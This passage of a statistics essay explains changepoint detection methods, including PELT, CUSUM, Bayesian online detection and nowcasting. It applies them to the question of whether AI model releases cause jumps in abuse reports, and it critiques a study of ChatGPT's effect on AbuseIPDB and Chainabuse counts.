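A segment is a stretch between two changepoints, and its cost measures how badly one set of coefficients fits it. Adding a changepoint reduces the total cost or leaves it the same, so without the penalty β the best solution would put a break almost everywhere.

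Two common penalties are the Akaike information criterion (AIC), with β = 2p, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), with β = p·ln n, where p is the number of coefficients that each changepoint adds. In our series each changepoint adds two, a date and a new average, so the penalties are 4 and about 5. If we measure fit by squared error, we have to multiply the penalties by the noise variance. Independent reports that average 20 a week have a variance of 20, which gives penalties of 80 and 99. The table shows the best solution for each number of breaks.

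| Breaks after week | Squared errors | Total, β = 80 (AIC) | Total, β = 99 (BIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 614 | 614 | 614 |
| 6 | 182 | 262 | 281 |
| 6 and 9 | 86 | **246** | 284 |
| 6, 7 and 9 | 73 | 313 | 370 |

Using the AIC gives two breaks, while using the BIC gives one. Adding the break after week 9 reduces the squared errors by 96, which is more than the AIC's penalty but less than the BIC's. An analyst who used the AIC might look for a second release to explain a break that appears only under that criterion.

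The result also depends on how misfit is measured. Squared error assumes constant noise, but the noise in counts grows with the average. With a measure based on the Poisson distribution, the second break improves the fit by only 3.0, less than the penalties of 4 and 5, so both criteria give one break. Neither calculation allows for steady growth. A method that fits only flat segments will split a gradual rise into steps, each of which will look like a break. To avoid this, the analyst can let each segment have a slope.

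There are 2,048 ways to divide twelve weeks into segments, and the number doubles with each extra week. PELT avoids checking them all by working forwards. For each week it finds the best solution so far, using the best solutions it has already stored for earlier weeks:

F(s) = the smallest value, over all earlier weeks t, of F(t) + cost of weeks t+1 to s + β

Here F(s) is the lowest total for the first s weeks, with F(0) set to −β so that the first segment carries no penalty.

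PELT also discards values of t that can no longer give the best solution. In our series with β = 80, the total that PELT minimizes is 412 for the first ten weeks if they have no break. The best solution for those weeks has a break after week 6 and a total of 227. Adding another break after week 10 would raise the total to 307, still less than 412. So whatever the later counts are, a solution whose first break comes after week 10 can't be the best one, and PELT stops considering it.

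PELT's pruning loses no accuracy, and Killick and colleagues show that its computing time grows in proportion to the length of the series if changepoints keep occurring as the series gets longer. Binary segmentation, an older and faster method, finds the best single break, splits the series there and repeats, which can miss the best overall solution. For four years of weekly counts, any of these methods is fast enough, and the choice of cost function and penalty matters much more than speed.

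### How precisely can a break be dated?

The date that fits best is only an estimate. For a single jump in the average with independent errors, Hansen gives an approximate 95% interval, due to Bai, of

estimated date ± 11 × (variance of the noise) / (size of the jump)²

When counts average 20 a week with a variance of 20, the interval for the break date extends about 2 weeks either side of the estimate for a jump of 10, and about 9 weeks for a jump of 5. If overdispersion raises the variance to 80, the interval for a jump of 5 extends 35 weeks either side, or well over a year in total.

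The length of the series does not appear in the formula. A longer series makes the averages before and after the break more precise, but only the weeks close to the break help to date it. Waiting another year will therefore not reveal whether a small break began in March or May. More cases per week would help, as would data from several platforms that changed at the same time.

Casini and Perron report that when a break is small, intervals from Bai's formula contain the true date less often than they should. A method by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller is more reliable but can give very wide intervals. Hansen applied both methods to a fall in the volatility of US economic growth. Bai's 90% interval ran from the second to the fourth quarter of 1983, while Elliott and Müller's ran from late 1980 to late 1993. Hansen advises reporting both intervals.

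### Breaks that coincide with releases

Even a well-dated break may have nothing to do with the nearest release. Suppose there are six major releases a year, and an analyst counts a break as a match if it falls within 14 days of one. Each release then has a 29-day window. If the windows do not overlap, they cover 6 × 29 = 174 days, so a date picked at random has a 48% chance of a match. With twelve evenly spaced releases, the chance is 95%. The chance is lower when releases cluster, because their windows overlap. Still, six a year is a modest assumption, since Anthropic alone released models in six different months of the year covered by its study of 832 banned accounts.

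A match is therefore weak evidence that a release caused the break. Suppose that every break caused by a release fell within 14 days of it. With six releases a year, a match would be only about twice as likely if a release had caused the break as if the break had fallen on a random date. With twelve releases, a match would be almost no evidence. Several breaks together can provide more evidence. If five unrelated breaks fell on random dates, the chance that each would match some release is about 2.5% with six releases a year. A match is also stronger evidence if an analyst wrote down beforehand that one particular model should increase one particular abuse from its access date, because a random break would then have only one window in which to match.

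### Placebo dates

The analyst runs the same test at many placebo dates, when nothing relevant happened, and checks whether the result at the release date stands out. The placebo results show how often the test finds a false break in this series, including those caused by autocorrelation or seasonality that the model missed.

Rafe and Das (2026), in *Coupled-NeuralHP*, tried this with every month of 2022. They used counts of US patent documents about AI and an index of Google searches for AI-related terms, which measure innovation and public attention, not misuse. For each month, they took about a year of data on either side and compared one model for the whole period with separate models for the two halves. Four months contained milestones, and the other eight served as placebos. The milestones were the releases of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, a White House document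 on AI rights, and the release of ChatGPT.

February, a placebo month, ranked first. DALL-E 2's month came second and ChatGPT's came 11th of 12. The average score was −2.09 for milestone months and −2.26 for placebo months, a small difference given how widely the scores varied. Rafe and Das report no robust break tied to a milestone.

This is a useful warning against testing only the date one has in mind, but it isn't good evidence that ChatGPT changed nothing. US patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so most of those published in the year after ChatGPT's release were filed before it. Some placebo periods also included time after the release. The year after February 2022 includes ChatGPT's first weeks, and the December placebo began the day after the launch. Eight placebos are also too few. A milestone unrelated to the data would still have a one-in-nine chance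 of ranking above all eight, so no single milestone could have met the usual 5% standard.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, used cleaner placebo dates. They studied whether people began to say words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", in 824,634 podcast episodes of mostly unscripted conversation. They moved the assumed changepoint one month at a time and measured how much the growth in the use of these words changed over the following 18 months, relative to comparison words. This study does not measure misuse either, but its design would suit misuse data.

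For the 28 dates whose 18-month windows ended before ChatGPT's release, the average change was close to zero. For the actual release date, it was +0.033, meaning the words became about 8% more common per year than they otherwise would have. The change peaked at +0.042 for September 2023, ten months after the release. This delay is consistent with a habit that spreads gradually, and it is why the best-fitting date can differ from the release date.

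The result at the release was larger than all 28 placebo results, which gives a p-value of 1 in 29, or 3.4%. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because neighbouring placebo dates share 17 of the 18 months that follow them. The 28 tests therefore cover only about two and a half separate periods. Misuse records are usually much shorter and would provide even fewer.

### Comparison series

A placebo date can't rule out that something else at the time of the release caused the break. For that, the analyst needs a comparison series, which should respond to the same outside events but not to the model. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison series from the change in the series of interest.

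Suppose, with invented numbers, that reports of AI-written phishing rise from 20 to 30 a week after a release, while reports of an unrelated phone scam to the same desk rise from 40 to 52, perhaps because people who saw news about the model remembered that the desk exists. A change in the share of victims who report multiplies both counts by the same factor, so we should compare ratios. Phishing rose by 50% and the phone scam by 30%, and 1.5 ÷ 1.3 = 1.15, which leaves an increase of 15%. With 26 weeks on each side and independent reports, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Subtracting the raw changes instead, 10 for phishing and 12 for the phone scam, would make the release seem to have reduced phishing.

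Comparing the affected series with another is valid only if the two would have moved together without the release. An analyst can check whether they moved together before the release, but not whether they would have kept doing so. The release must also not affect the comparison series. If phone scammers switch to AI-written phishing, for example, phishing rises and phone scams fall, so an analyst comparing the two counts the switch twice. Because general-purpose models can help with many kinds of abuse, it is hard to find one that a release doesn't affect. Regions where a company doesn't offer its model may be better comparisons, as long as few offenders there get around the restriction.

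When no single series is a good match, an analyst can build a comparison series from several. Yakura and colleagues compared each word with a weighted average of neutral words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its comparison 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. They then repeated the calculation with 100 neutral words in place of "delve", which is like testing placebo dates but changes the word instead of the date. None of the 100 words departed from its comparison as sharply.

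Yakura and colleagues tested for changes in word use at ChatGPT's release date. When they ranked words only by how clearly their use had changed, the four steepest falls were "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus", because the COVID-19 news cycle was ending. They conclude that a changepoint test can identify which words changed in use but cannot by itself establish the cause. They also found a jump in the filler word "um" in YouTube's transcripts from around May 2020 and suspected that YouTube had changed its transcription software, so they transcribed all the recordings themselves with one fixed model. A company that keeps its old logs could do the same for misuse by running one detector over the whole period.

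### Reversals

If access to a model causes abuse, removing access should reduce it. A reversal is strong evidence because any other explanation has to account for changes at two dates, in opposite directions. The analyst adds terms to the interrupted time series equation for a second jump and a second change of slope at the date of the withdrawal. The chickenpox study used this kind of equation for two different events more than five years apart, a second vaccine dose in 2014 and pandemic measures in 2020. But if a company withdraws a model after three weeks, the analyst will have too few observations in between to estimate a slope.

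Abuse may also fall for other reasons. Grok's image posts dropped after X restricted the feature, but interest in the trend might have faded anyway, so an analyst would have to check whether the fall was faster than any decline already under way. The cause is similarly unclear for the word "delve", whose use in science and technology podcasts later fell to 15% below the comparison. By then, newer OpenAI models used the word less, and people had also begun to recognise it as a sign of AI writing.

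The absence of a reversal doesn't rule out the model as the cause either, because offenders can keep the malware, scripts and skills they acquired while they had access, or switch to an equally capable model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't withdraw it.

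## How soon can a break be detected while it is happening?

The tests described so far examine a series after the fact and are poor at finding recent breaks. An abuse team that must decide this week whether to tighten safeguards needs an answer sooner. Rerunning a Chow test or PELT every week will eventually flag a break in a stable series, because each run adds another chance of a false positive.

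Live monitoring methods allow some false alarms and control how often they happen. The average run length is the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time from a changepoint to the resulting alarm, measured here in weekly counts.

The oldest method, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories in the 1920s, raises an alarm when a single observation reaches a limit. Suppose an abuse desk receives an average of 20 independent reports a week and sets the limit at 35. False alarms will occur about once every 670 weeks. If the average rises to 30, the alarm will take about five weeks to go off, and if it rises to 22, about three years. The method is slow because it uses only the latest week's count. Ten weeks in a row with 30 reports would be overwhelming evidence of a change but would not set off the alarm.

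### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a method in 1954 that accumulates evidence from week to week. Its name, CUSUM, is short for "cumulative sum". For counts, the sum is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t·ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀))

Here x_t is the count in week t, λ₀ is the normal average and λ₁ is the higher average that the analyst wants to detect. The amount added each week is the logarithm of the ratio of the count's probability if the average is λ₁ to its probability if the average is λ₀. With λ₀ = 20 and λ₁ = 30, this amount is 0.405·x_t − 10, so counts of 25 or more raise the sum and smaller counts lower it.

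The invented series from the previous section averaged 20 for six weeks, and then misusers gained access to a model. All six counts were below 25, so S stayed at zero. The table shows the weeks that followed.

| Week | Count | Added to the sum | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 22 | −1.08 | 0 |
| 7 | 31 | +2.57 | 2.57 |
| 8 | 26 | +0.54 | 3.11 |
| 9 | 27 | +0.95 | 4.06 |
| 10 | 38 | +5.41 | 9.47 |

The analyst raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. Halme and Koivunen (2026) explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that if the threshold is b, the average run length is at least e^b. A threshold of ln 520 = 6.25 therefore guarantees an average of at most one false alarm every 520 weeks, or ten years. S passes this threshold in week 10, so the detection delay is four weeks. S was last at zero in week 6, which correctly suggests that the break came at the start of week 7.

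Resetting the sum to zero is essential because S would otherwise fall by 1.9 on average in a normal week and be near −49 after half a year. If a jump to 30 came then, S would rise by only about 2.2 a week and take more than five months to get back to zero.

A gradual rise takes longer to detect than a jump. If the average starts at 20 and grows by two a week, and each count equals the average, S stays at zero until the count reaches 26. S passes the threshold in the seventh week, when the count is 32.

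### The limit on speed

After a break, S rises each week by an average of

D = λ₁·ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

This is the information per week, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how easily one week's count distinguishes the new average from the old one. Dividing the height of the threshold by the weekly rise gives an approximate delay:

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

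When false alarms are very rare, no method can detect a break much faster than this formula predicts, and CUSUM achieves that delay. For a rise from 20 to 30, D is 2.16, so with one false alarm in 520 weeks the delay is ln(520) / D = 6.25 / 2.16, or about 3 weeks. For a rise from 20 to 22, D is 0.097 and the delay is about 65 weeks.

The estimate of 65 weeks is too pessimistic. The formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare, and for a small change, one in ten years is not rare enough. With a threshold of 6.25, a CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 22 would produce about one false alarm in 170 years. The analyst can lower the threshold to about 3.5 and still have only one in ten years.

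Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use a more accurate approximation by the statistician David Siegmund. In terms of the sum above, it is

average run length = (e^u − u − 1) / (δ²/2)

delay = (e^−u + u − 1) / (δ²/2)

where δ is the size of the jump in standard deviations, and u is the threshold plus 1.17·δ. The extra term allows for S usually overshooting the threshold instead of landing exactly on it. The table shows the delays this gives for a series that averages 20, treating the counts as normally distributed with a variance of 20.

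| New average | One false alarm in 2 years | In 10 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.8 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
| 25 | 5 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 22 | 17 weeks | 31 weeks | 46 weeks |

With one false alarm in ten years, a rise from 20 to 22 takes about 31 weeks to detect, less than half the delay the simple formula gives. Simulations in *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) support the lower figure. The rise is a shift of 0.45 standard deviations. In the simulations, a CUSUM that uses only the signs and ranks of the observations, set to give one false alarm every 500 periods on average, took about 25 periods to detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations and 37 to detect one of 0.375.

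Stricter protection against false alarms delays the detection of small breaks much more than that of large ones. Reducing false alarms from one every two years to one every 50 years delays the detection of a jump to 30 by little more than a week, but delays that of a jump to 22 by more than six months. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

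Whether these delays are short enough depends partly on how soon another release follows. Anthropic released models about every eight weeks between May 2025 and February 2026, and it announced Mythos Preview two months later. At that pace, an analyst would usually detect a jump from 20 to 30 before the company's next release. Detecting a rise from 20 to 22 would take long enough for three or four more models to come out. The alarm might then go off just after the fourth, and an analyst who attributed the rise to the latest release would blame the wrong model. Releases from other companies make this kind of mistake more likely.

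More data would shorten the delay. If ten similar desks pooled their reports, a 10% rise would take their combined weekly average from 200 to 220, and the delay would fall from 31 weeks to about five. This assumes that the release affects all ten desks equally and that their reports are independent.

### Choosing what to detect

In the worst case, CUSUM detects a change faster than any other method if the analyst knows the distribution of the data before and after the change. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, stress that this reliance on known distributions is a weakness, because CUSUM is no longer optimal when the assumed distributions are wrong. This is a problem for monitoring misuse because the analyst seldom knows how large the next break will be.

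Designing the CUSUM for too large an increase delays detection more than designing it for too small a one. Suppose she designs it to detect a rise to 30 and allows one false alarm in ten years. If the average rises only to 22, the sum still tends to drift downwards, and by Siegmund's approximation the alarm takes about 77 weeks, instead of 31 with a CUSUM designed for 22. If she designs it for 22 and the average rises to 30, the alarm takes about 4.4 weeks instead of 2.5. She should therefore set λ₁ at the smallest increase worth acting on. She could also run several CUSUMs at once, each designed for a different increase, or use an adaptive version that estimates the new average as it runs.

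Running several CUSUMs or watching several kinds of abuse increases the number of false alarms. Ten independent series that each average one false alarm every ten years will together produce about one a year. Reducing the overall rate to one every ten years requires an average run length of 5,200 weeks for each series. Detecting a jump to 30 then takes 3.4 weeks instead of 2.5, and detecting a jump to 22 takes 53 weeks instead of 31.

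Overdispersion is a bigger problem. In the earlier example, where reports come in campaigns of four, the variance is 80 instead of 20. A CUSUM designed for a jump to 30 that should give one false alarm in ten years will then give one about every three months. The analyst can replace the Poisson distribution in the sum with one that has the right variance, but detecting the jump still takes about eight weeks because the data contain less information. Overdispersion is common in disease surveillance. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), which describes free software for detecting outbreaks, lists it among the typical properties of count data, along with low counts and past outbreaks.

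### Bayesian online changepoint detection

CUSUM produces an alarm, but a forecaster also needs to know how likely a break is and what to expect next week. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) introduced a method that provides both. Whenever a new count arrives, the method updates the probability of each possible run length, which is the time since the last changepoint.

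Each week, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero. The probability that it drops is the hazard, H. If the hazard is constant at 0.02, the analyst expects a break about once every 50 weeks. The update has four steps.

1. For each run length r, calculate π_r, the probability of the new count given only the data since that run began.
2. Calculate the growth probabilities. The weight of run length r + 1 is the old weight of r × π_r × (1 − H).
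3. Calculate the changepoint probability. The weight of run length 0 is the sum, over all r, of the old weight of r × π_r × H.
4. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.

Gundersen (2019), in a tutorial also titled *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, points out that this resembles the standard algorithm for hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state changes over time and affects the data. Here that state is the run length.

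To calculate π_r for counts, the analyst can use a gamma–Poisson model. Within a run, counts follow a Poisson distribution around an unknown average. Her uncertainty about that average follows a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, as though she had already seen b weeks with a total of a reports. After n weeks with a total of s reports, the parameters become A = a + s and B = b + n. The probability that the next count is x then follows a negative binomial distribution:

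P(x) = [Γ(A + x) / (Γ(A)·x!)] × [B/(B + 1)]^A × [1/(B + 1)]^x

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. The forecast has a mean of A/B and a variance of (A/B)·(1 + 1/B). The forecast is wider than a Poisson distribution because the average is uncertain, and it narrows as the run gets longer. Adams and MacKay used this model on the dates of coal-mining explosions between 1851 and 1962, with a hazard of one in 1,000 weeks.

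### Four weeks by hand

Suppose the analyst has 26 weeks of counts, ending with week 6, that total 520. She is sure that they contain no break, but there is a 2% chance that one is happening now. For a new run she chooses a = 5 and b = 0.2, so she expects an average of about 25 a week, give or take 11. For the old run, A is 525 and B is 26.2.

In week 7 the count is 31. The old run gives this a probability of 0.0060, and a new run gives it 0.0236. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives

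old run: 0.98 × 0.0060 = 0.0058

new run: 0.02 × 0.0236 = 0.0005

The new run now has 7.5% of the total. Each run then has a 98% chance of continuing and a 2% chance of ending after week 7. The table shows the probabilities after this step and the three that follow, with the forecast for the next week.

| After week | Count | Old run continues | New run began in week 7 | New run began later | Run length is zero | Next forecast |
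|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31 | 91% | 7% | – | 2% | 21.2 |
| 8 | 26 | 87% | 9% | 2% | 2% | 21.5 |
| 9 | 27 | 78% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 22.3 |
| 10 | 38 | 6% | 70% | 22% | 2% | 30.1 |

For three weeks, the evidence builds slowly. Counts of 26 and 27 are only a little high for an average of 20, and the forecast barely moves. The count of 38 then makes it very unlikely that the old run has continued, and the forecast jumps from 22 to 30, though it still rises only after the counts do.

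The probability that the run length is zero stays at 2% throughout, even in week 10. This follows from the steps above. The weight of run length zero is H times the sum of all old weights × π_r, while the growth probabilities add up to (1 − H) times the same sum. The total is the sum itself, and dividing by it leaves

P(r_t = 0) = H

whatever the data. In this version of the algorithm, a run length of zero means that the break comes after the latest count, so no observation from the new run exists yet. Evidence for a break can appear only as later counts make run lengths of one, two or more weeks more probable.

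An analyst who waits for the probability of run length zero to rise will therefore never raise an alarm. The documentation for a software package on docs.rs recommends watching the most probable run length instead and reporting a changepoint when it drops. In the example, the most probable run length falls from 29 weeks to 4 in week 10. Fast-BOCPD's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* uses a different convention, in which the latest count already belongs to the new run. Under that convention, the probability of run length zero would rise to 7.5% in week 7. Anyone setting an alarm needs to know which convention the software uses.

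Another option is to raise an alarm when the probability of any recent break exceeds a threshold. In the example, that probability reaches 94% in week 10, the same week that CUSUM raises its alarm. For a single break and a constant hazard, the mathematician Albert Shiryaev proved in the 1960s that a threshold on this probability gives the best trade-off between delay and false alarms. With a threshold of 90%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, provided the hazard and the model of the counts are right.

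### Outliers, wrong hazards and wrong models

A single extreme value can look like two changepoints, one just before it and one just after, as *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) describes. If a single campaign had raised the count in week 7 to 60, the probability that the old run was continuing would have fallen below one in a million. If the count had then returned to 20 in week 8, the algorithm would have put the probability of a second break at about 98%.

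This happens with real data too. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) applied the standard method to the Dow Jones share index on the day of the 2013 "Twitter flash crash", when prices briefly collapsed. The standard method found three false changepoints. The paper's robust version, which limits how much an extreme value can affect the estimates, found none.

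Researchers have proposed several other remedies:

- *Bernstein Polynomial Processes* uses a distribution with heavy tails, so that extreme values are less surprising.
- *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) checks whether each recent observation is an outlier and removes it if so.
- *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018) introduced the first robust version of the method, but it needs a lot of computation. The version by Altamirano and colleagues is more than ten times faster, although that hardly matters for weekly counts.

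All of these methods involve a compromise, because the first week of a real break can look exactly like an outlier. A method that discounts extreme values will usually need more weeks of data to register a large jump. But a brief spike in misuse can also be an emergency. Grok's surge in sexualised images lasted only days at its height, and a system that dismissed those days as outliers would have missed the harm. A sensible system would use a simple limit on single observations to catch spikes and a robust method to detect lasting breaks.

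The hazard matters most when the evidence is moderate. If the analyst in the example had used a hazard of 0.002 instead of 0.02, expecting a break about once in ten years, the old run would still have a probability of about 40% after week 10, instead of 6%. She would need at least one more high count to be confident. Analysts typically keep the hazard fixed, but *Sequential Kalman filter for fast online changepoint detection in longitudinal health records* (2023) notes that it can vary with outside information, such as local COVID-19 infections. An analyst could similarly raise it at a known release.

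The standard model also assumes that counts within a run are independent and share one average. If a scam campaign lasts several weeks, the algorithm may wrongly flag it as a new run. *Bayesian Autoregressive Online Change-Point Detection with Time-Varying Parameters* (2024) addresses this by letting each observation depend on the ones before it. Overdispersion, seasonal patterns and gradual rises can also produce false changepoints, as they do in tests of past breaks. In each case the analyst has to change the model of the counts, because changing the hazard won't fix the problem.

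### Breaks hidden by late reports

The examples so far assume that the desk knows each week's full count when the week ends. But a victim may take weeks to notice a scam and report it. If the desk dates cases by when the abuse happened, the counts for the latest weeks will always be incomplete.

Suppose that 40% of reports arrive in the week of the abuse, 30% a week later, 20% two weeks later and 10% three weeks later. Suppose also that the number of abuses that victims will eventually report jumps from 20 to 30 a week in week 7. The table shows what the desk can see at the end of week 9, using invented numbers without random variation.

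| Week of abuse | Final count | Reported by end of week 9 | Share expected by then | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20 |
| 7 | 30 | 27 | 90% | 30 |
| 8 | 30 | 21 | 70% | 30 |
| 9 | 30 | 12 | 40% | 30 |

The raw counts seem to rise briefly and then fall steeply. With the full counts, a CUSUM whose threshold is 4.6 would raise an alarm at the end of week 9. With the raw counts, S would not pass 4.6 until the end of week 11, and then only if the analyst recalculated it for earlier weeks as late reports came in. Its value for the latest week would still be zero.

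The last column is a nowcast, an estimate of how many events have happened, including those nobody has reported. Epidemiologists use nowcasts because hospitals and laboratories also report late. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) start with a table that has a row for each date of illness and a column for each length of delay. Recent rows are incomplete, so they use older rows to estimate the share of cases that arrives after each delay. They then divide each recent count by the share expected so far, as in the table above, where 12 / 0.40 = 30.

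Johnson and colleagues measure the uncertainty by repeating the calculation for past dates, using only the reports available at the time, and comparing the results with the final counts. Their nowcasts were more accurate than the raw counts for German COVID-19 hospital admissions and English norovirus cases. Some analysts discard the partial counts for recent days and forecast those days from earlier ones. *An application of nowcasting methods*, another study of norovirus in England, found that using the partial counts worked better, although the results depended on how consistently laboratories reported.

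A nowcast corrects the bias but is less precise than a full count. The estimate of 30 for week 9 is based on only 12 reports and has a standard deviation of about 8.7, compared with 5.5 for a full count of 30. Treating nowcasts as full counts in a CUSUM will therefore produce too many false alarms. A simpler approach is to compare only the reports that arrive in the week of the abuse, which would rise from 8 to 12. By Siegmund's approximation, detecting that rise takes about five weeks, twice as long as with full counts. Adding the late reports for earlier weeks would recover some of the lost time.

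Nowcasts also assume that reporting delays stay the same. *Joint Bayesian Nowcasting of Severe Acute Respiratory Illness and COVID‐19 Positives*, a study of Brazilian data, notes that delays can vary over time and between places as reporting efficiency and resources change. A model release could change them too. Suppose news coverage leads victims to report sooner, so that 60% of reports arrive in the first week instead of 40%, while the true number stays at 20. The desk again receives 12 reports in the first week, and the nowcast is still 30. The analyst would see a break that did not happen and discover the mistake only when few late reports arrived over the next three weeks. She can protect against this by checking each week whether the mix of early and late reports has changed.

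All of these corrections require both the date each abuse happened and the date somebody reported it. Public abuse desks can collect both, but company threat reports often give only a vague date for the abuse. No method can detect a break within weeks from yearly totals such as NCMEC's.

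## Does misuse jump when a model is released, or rise later?

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gave the general public its first free access to a capable language model, which makes it a natural place to look for a break. Luu and Samuel (2025) tested for one most directly in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* and found an immediate jump in two public records of abuse. AI-written text, which is easier to trace to a model, spread much more slowly. In later cases, the lag from release to misuse ranges from days to many months. It seems to depend mainly on how much offenders have to learn, build or obtain before a new model is useful to them.

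### The test of ChatGPT's release

Luu and Samuel used weekly counts from two public reporting sites, AbuseIPDB for malicious internet addresses and Chainabuse for cryptocurrency scams. The AbuseIPDB series runs from January 2022 to 29 October 2023 and contains 464 million reported addresses. An address reported in several weeks presumably counts each time. The Chainabuse series runs from January 2021 to 10 October 2023.

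They fitted an interrupted time series regression to each series, with the changepoint set at ChatGPT's release. They then repeated the analysis with an ARIMA model in which each week's error could depend on the previous week's. For Chainabuse, the ARIMA model also included the price of Bitcoin, because a rising price may attract both investors and scammers.

| | AbuseIPDB, regression | AbuseIPDB, ARIMA | Chainabuse, regression | Chainabuse, ARIMA with Bitcoin price |
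|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level per week | 3,931,000 | 3,931,000 | 529 | 870 |
| Weekly growth before release | 14,110 | 14,110 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Jump at release | 1,120,000 | 1,120,000 | 722 | 700 |
| 95% interval for the jump | 625,000 to 1,610,000 | 518,000 to 1,720,000 | 416 to 1,028 | 58 to 1,342 |
| Change in weekly growth | −16,670 | −16,670 | +10.2 | +13.6 |
| p-value for that change | 0.079 | 0.404 | 0.044 | 0.263 |

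The old trends would have reached about 4.6 million addresses and 950 scam reports a week by the end of November 2022, so the jumps were increases of about 24% and 76% over those levels.

Both jumps remain statistically significant in the ARIMA models, although the interval for Chainabuse becomes very wide. The faster growth on Chainabuse after the release is no longer statistically significant in these models. Bitcoin's price makes no detectable difference.

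The check on AbuseIPDB may be unreliable. Its four main estimates match those of the original regression to the last printed digit, which is unusual when a model accounts for autocorrelation. The published interval for the correlation between weeks, 0.52 to 0.80, also isn't centred on the published estimate of 0.60. This could be because the software started from the regression's estimates and stopped before improving on them.

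After the AbuseIPDB jump of 1.12 million, the estimated decline was 16,670 a week. Luu and Samuel call this decline trivial because it is small compared with the jump, but over 47 weeks it would have removed about 780,000 of the 1.12 million. The estimate is too uncertain to show that the jump faded, but the data do not establish a lasting increase either.

### Did crime jump, or only the reports?

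A chatbot seems unlikely to have raised the AbuseIPDB count by a quarter within weeks. According to Packt's *Investigating suspicious inbound IPs using AbuseIPDB*, the site covers activity such as port scans, vulnerability scans and malicious mail servers. Attackers had automated this work long before ChatGPT. They would need more machines to increase the number of reported addresses, and a chatbot doesn't supply any. It could help someone write malware that takes over other people's machines, but that would probably take longer. Companies can also connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so a few large new contributors could add many reports without any new attacks.

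The published coefficients don't show that the jump came after the release. Suppose the series had been flat apart from a single jump of 1.64 million at the start of November 2022, four weeks before ChatGPT's release. With 48 weeks of data on each side of the release, the same regression would estimate growth of about 15,700 a week beforehand, a jump of 1.12 million at the release, and a change in growth of about −15,700. The published estimates are close to these, at 14,110, 1.12 million and −16,670. The weekly counts could show whether the jump came in early November or at the release. So could a test at placebo dates, which would find a larger jump in early November than at the release if the jump had come early.

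Luu and Samuel did not test placebo dates or use a control series, though they mention that a control series can help rule out other explanations. They advise caution about causality. Comparing report types within AbuseIPDB might be informative. If ChatGPT helped offenders mainly by writing text, reports of malicious mail servers should have risen more than reports of port scans.

The AbuseIPDB data have two further problems. The series contains no December before the release, so the regression cannot correct for seasonal patterns. The site also publishes only the last 30 days of reports, so Luu and Samuel rebuilt the series from copies in an internet archive. They do not discuss whether it has gaps. Their fitted lines average about 5 million addresses a week. At that rate, the total of 464 million covers about 93 of the 95 weeks, so few whole weeks can be missing, but some weeks may lack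 a few days.

A more serious problem is that the Chainabuse series begins more than 16 months before Chainabuse launched. TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse, the Multi-Chain Scam Reporting Tool* (2022) dates the launch to 18 May 2022. On that day, the blockchain with the most reports had 249, according to The Block's *TRM Labs unveils community-driven scam reporting platform* (2022). The site covered seven blockchains, so it held at most about 1,700 reports. Yet the regression implies about 49,000 reports in the weeks before the launch, so nearly all of them must have been added later.

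A likely source is BitcoinAbuse, an older site where people reported Bitcoin addresses. *Sorting Out the Bad Seeds* (Gomez, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2024) found that BitcoinAbuse began redirecting its users to Chainabuse in early June 2023. TRM Labs (2023) announced on 11 October, the day after the Chainabuse series ends, that it had acquired BitcoinAbuse and combined the two sites' records. Gomez and colleagues estimate that BitcoinAbuse alone received about 54,000 reports in 2021, but the regression implies only 33,000 for that year. If Chainabuse is missing a larger share of older reports than of newer ones, its count will rise over time even if the number of scams does not.

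People may also have switched from BitcoinAbuse to Chainabuse. BitcoinAbuse received about 1,290 reports a week in 2022 and 630 a week in the first five months of 2023. That fall of about 660 is almost as large as the jump of 722 on Chainabuse, so total reports may hardly have changed, although the yearly figures do not show when the fall began.

Even steady growth in the new site's popularity could look like a break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the series stayed at 500 reports a week until Chainabuse launched and then grew by 15 a week, with no change when ChatGPT came out. A straight line fitted to the whole period before ChatGPT would miss most of this growth, so the regression would show a false jump of about 220 at the release and a false increase in weekly growth of about 12. These errors would account for all of the published change in growth and about a third of the published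 jump.

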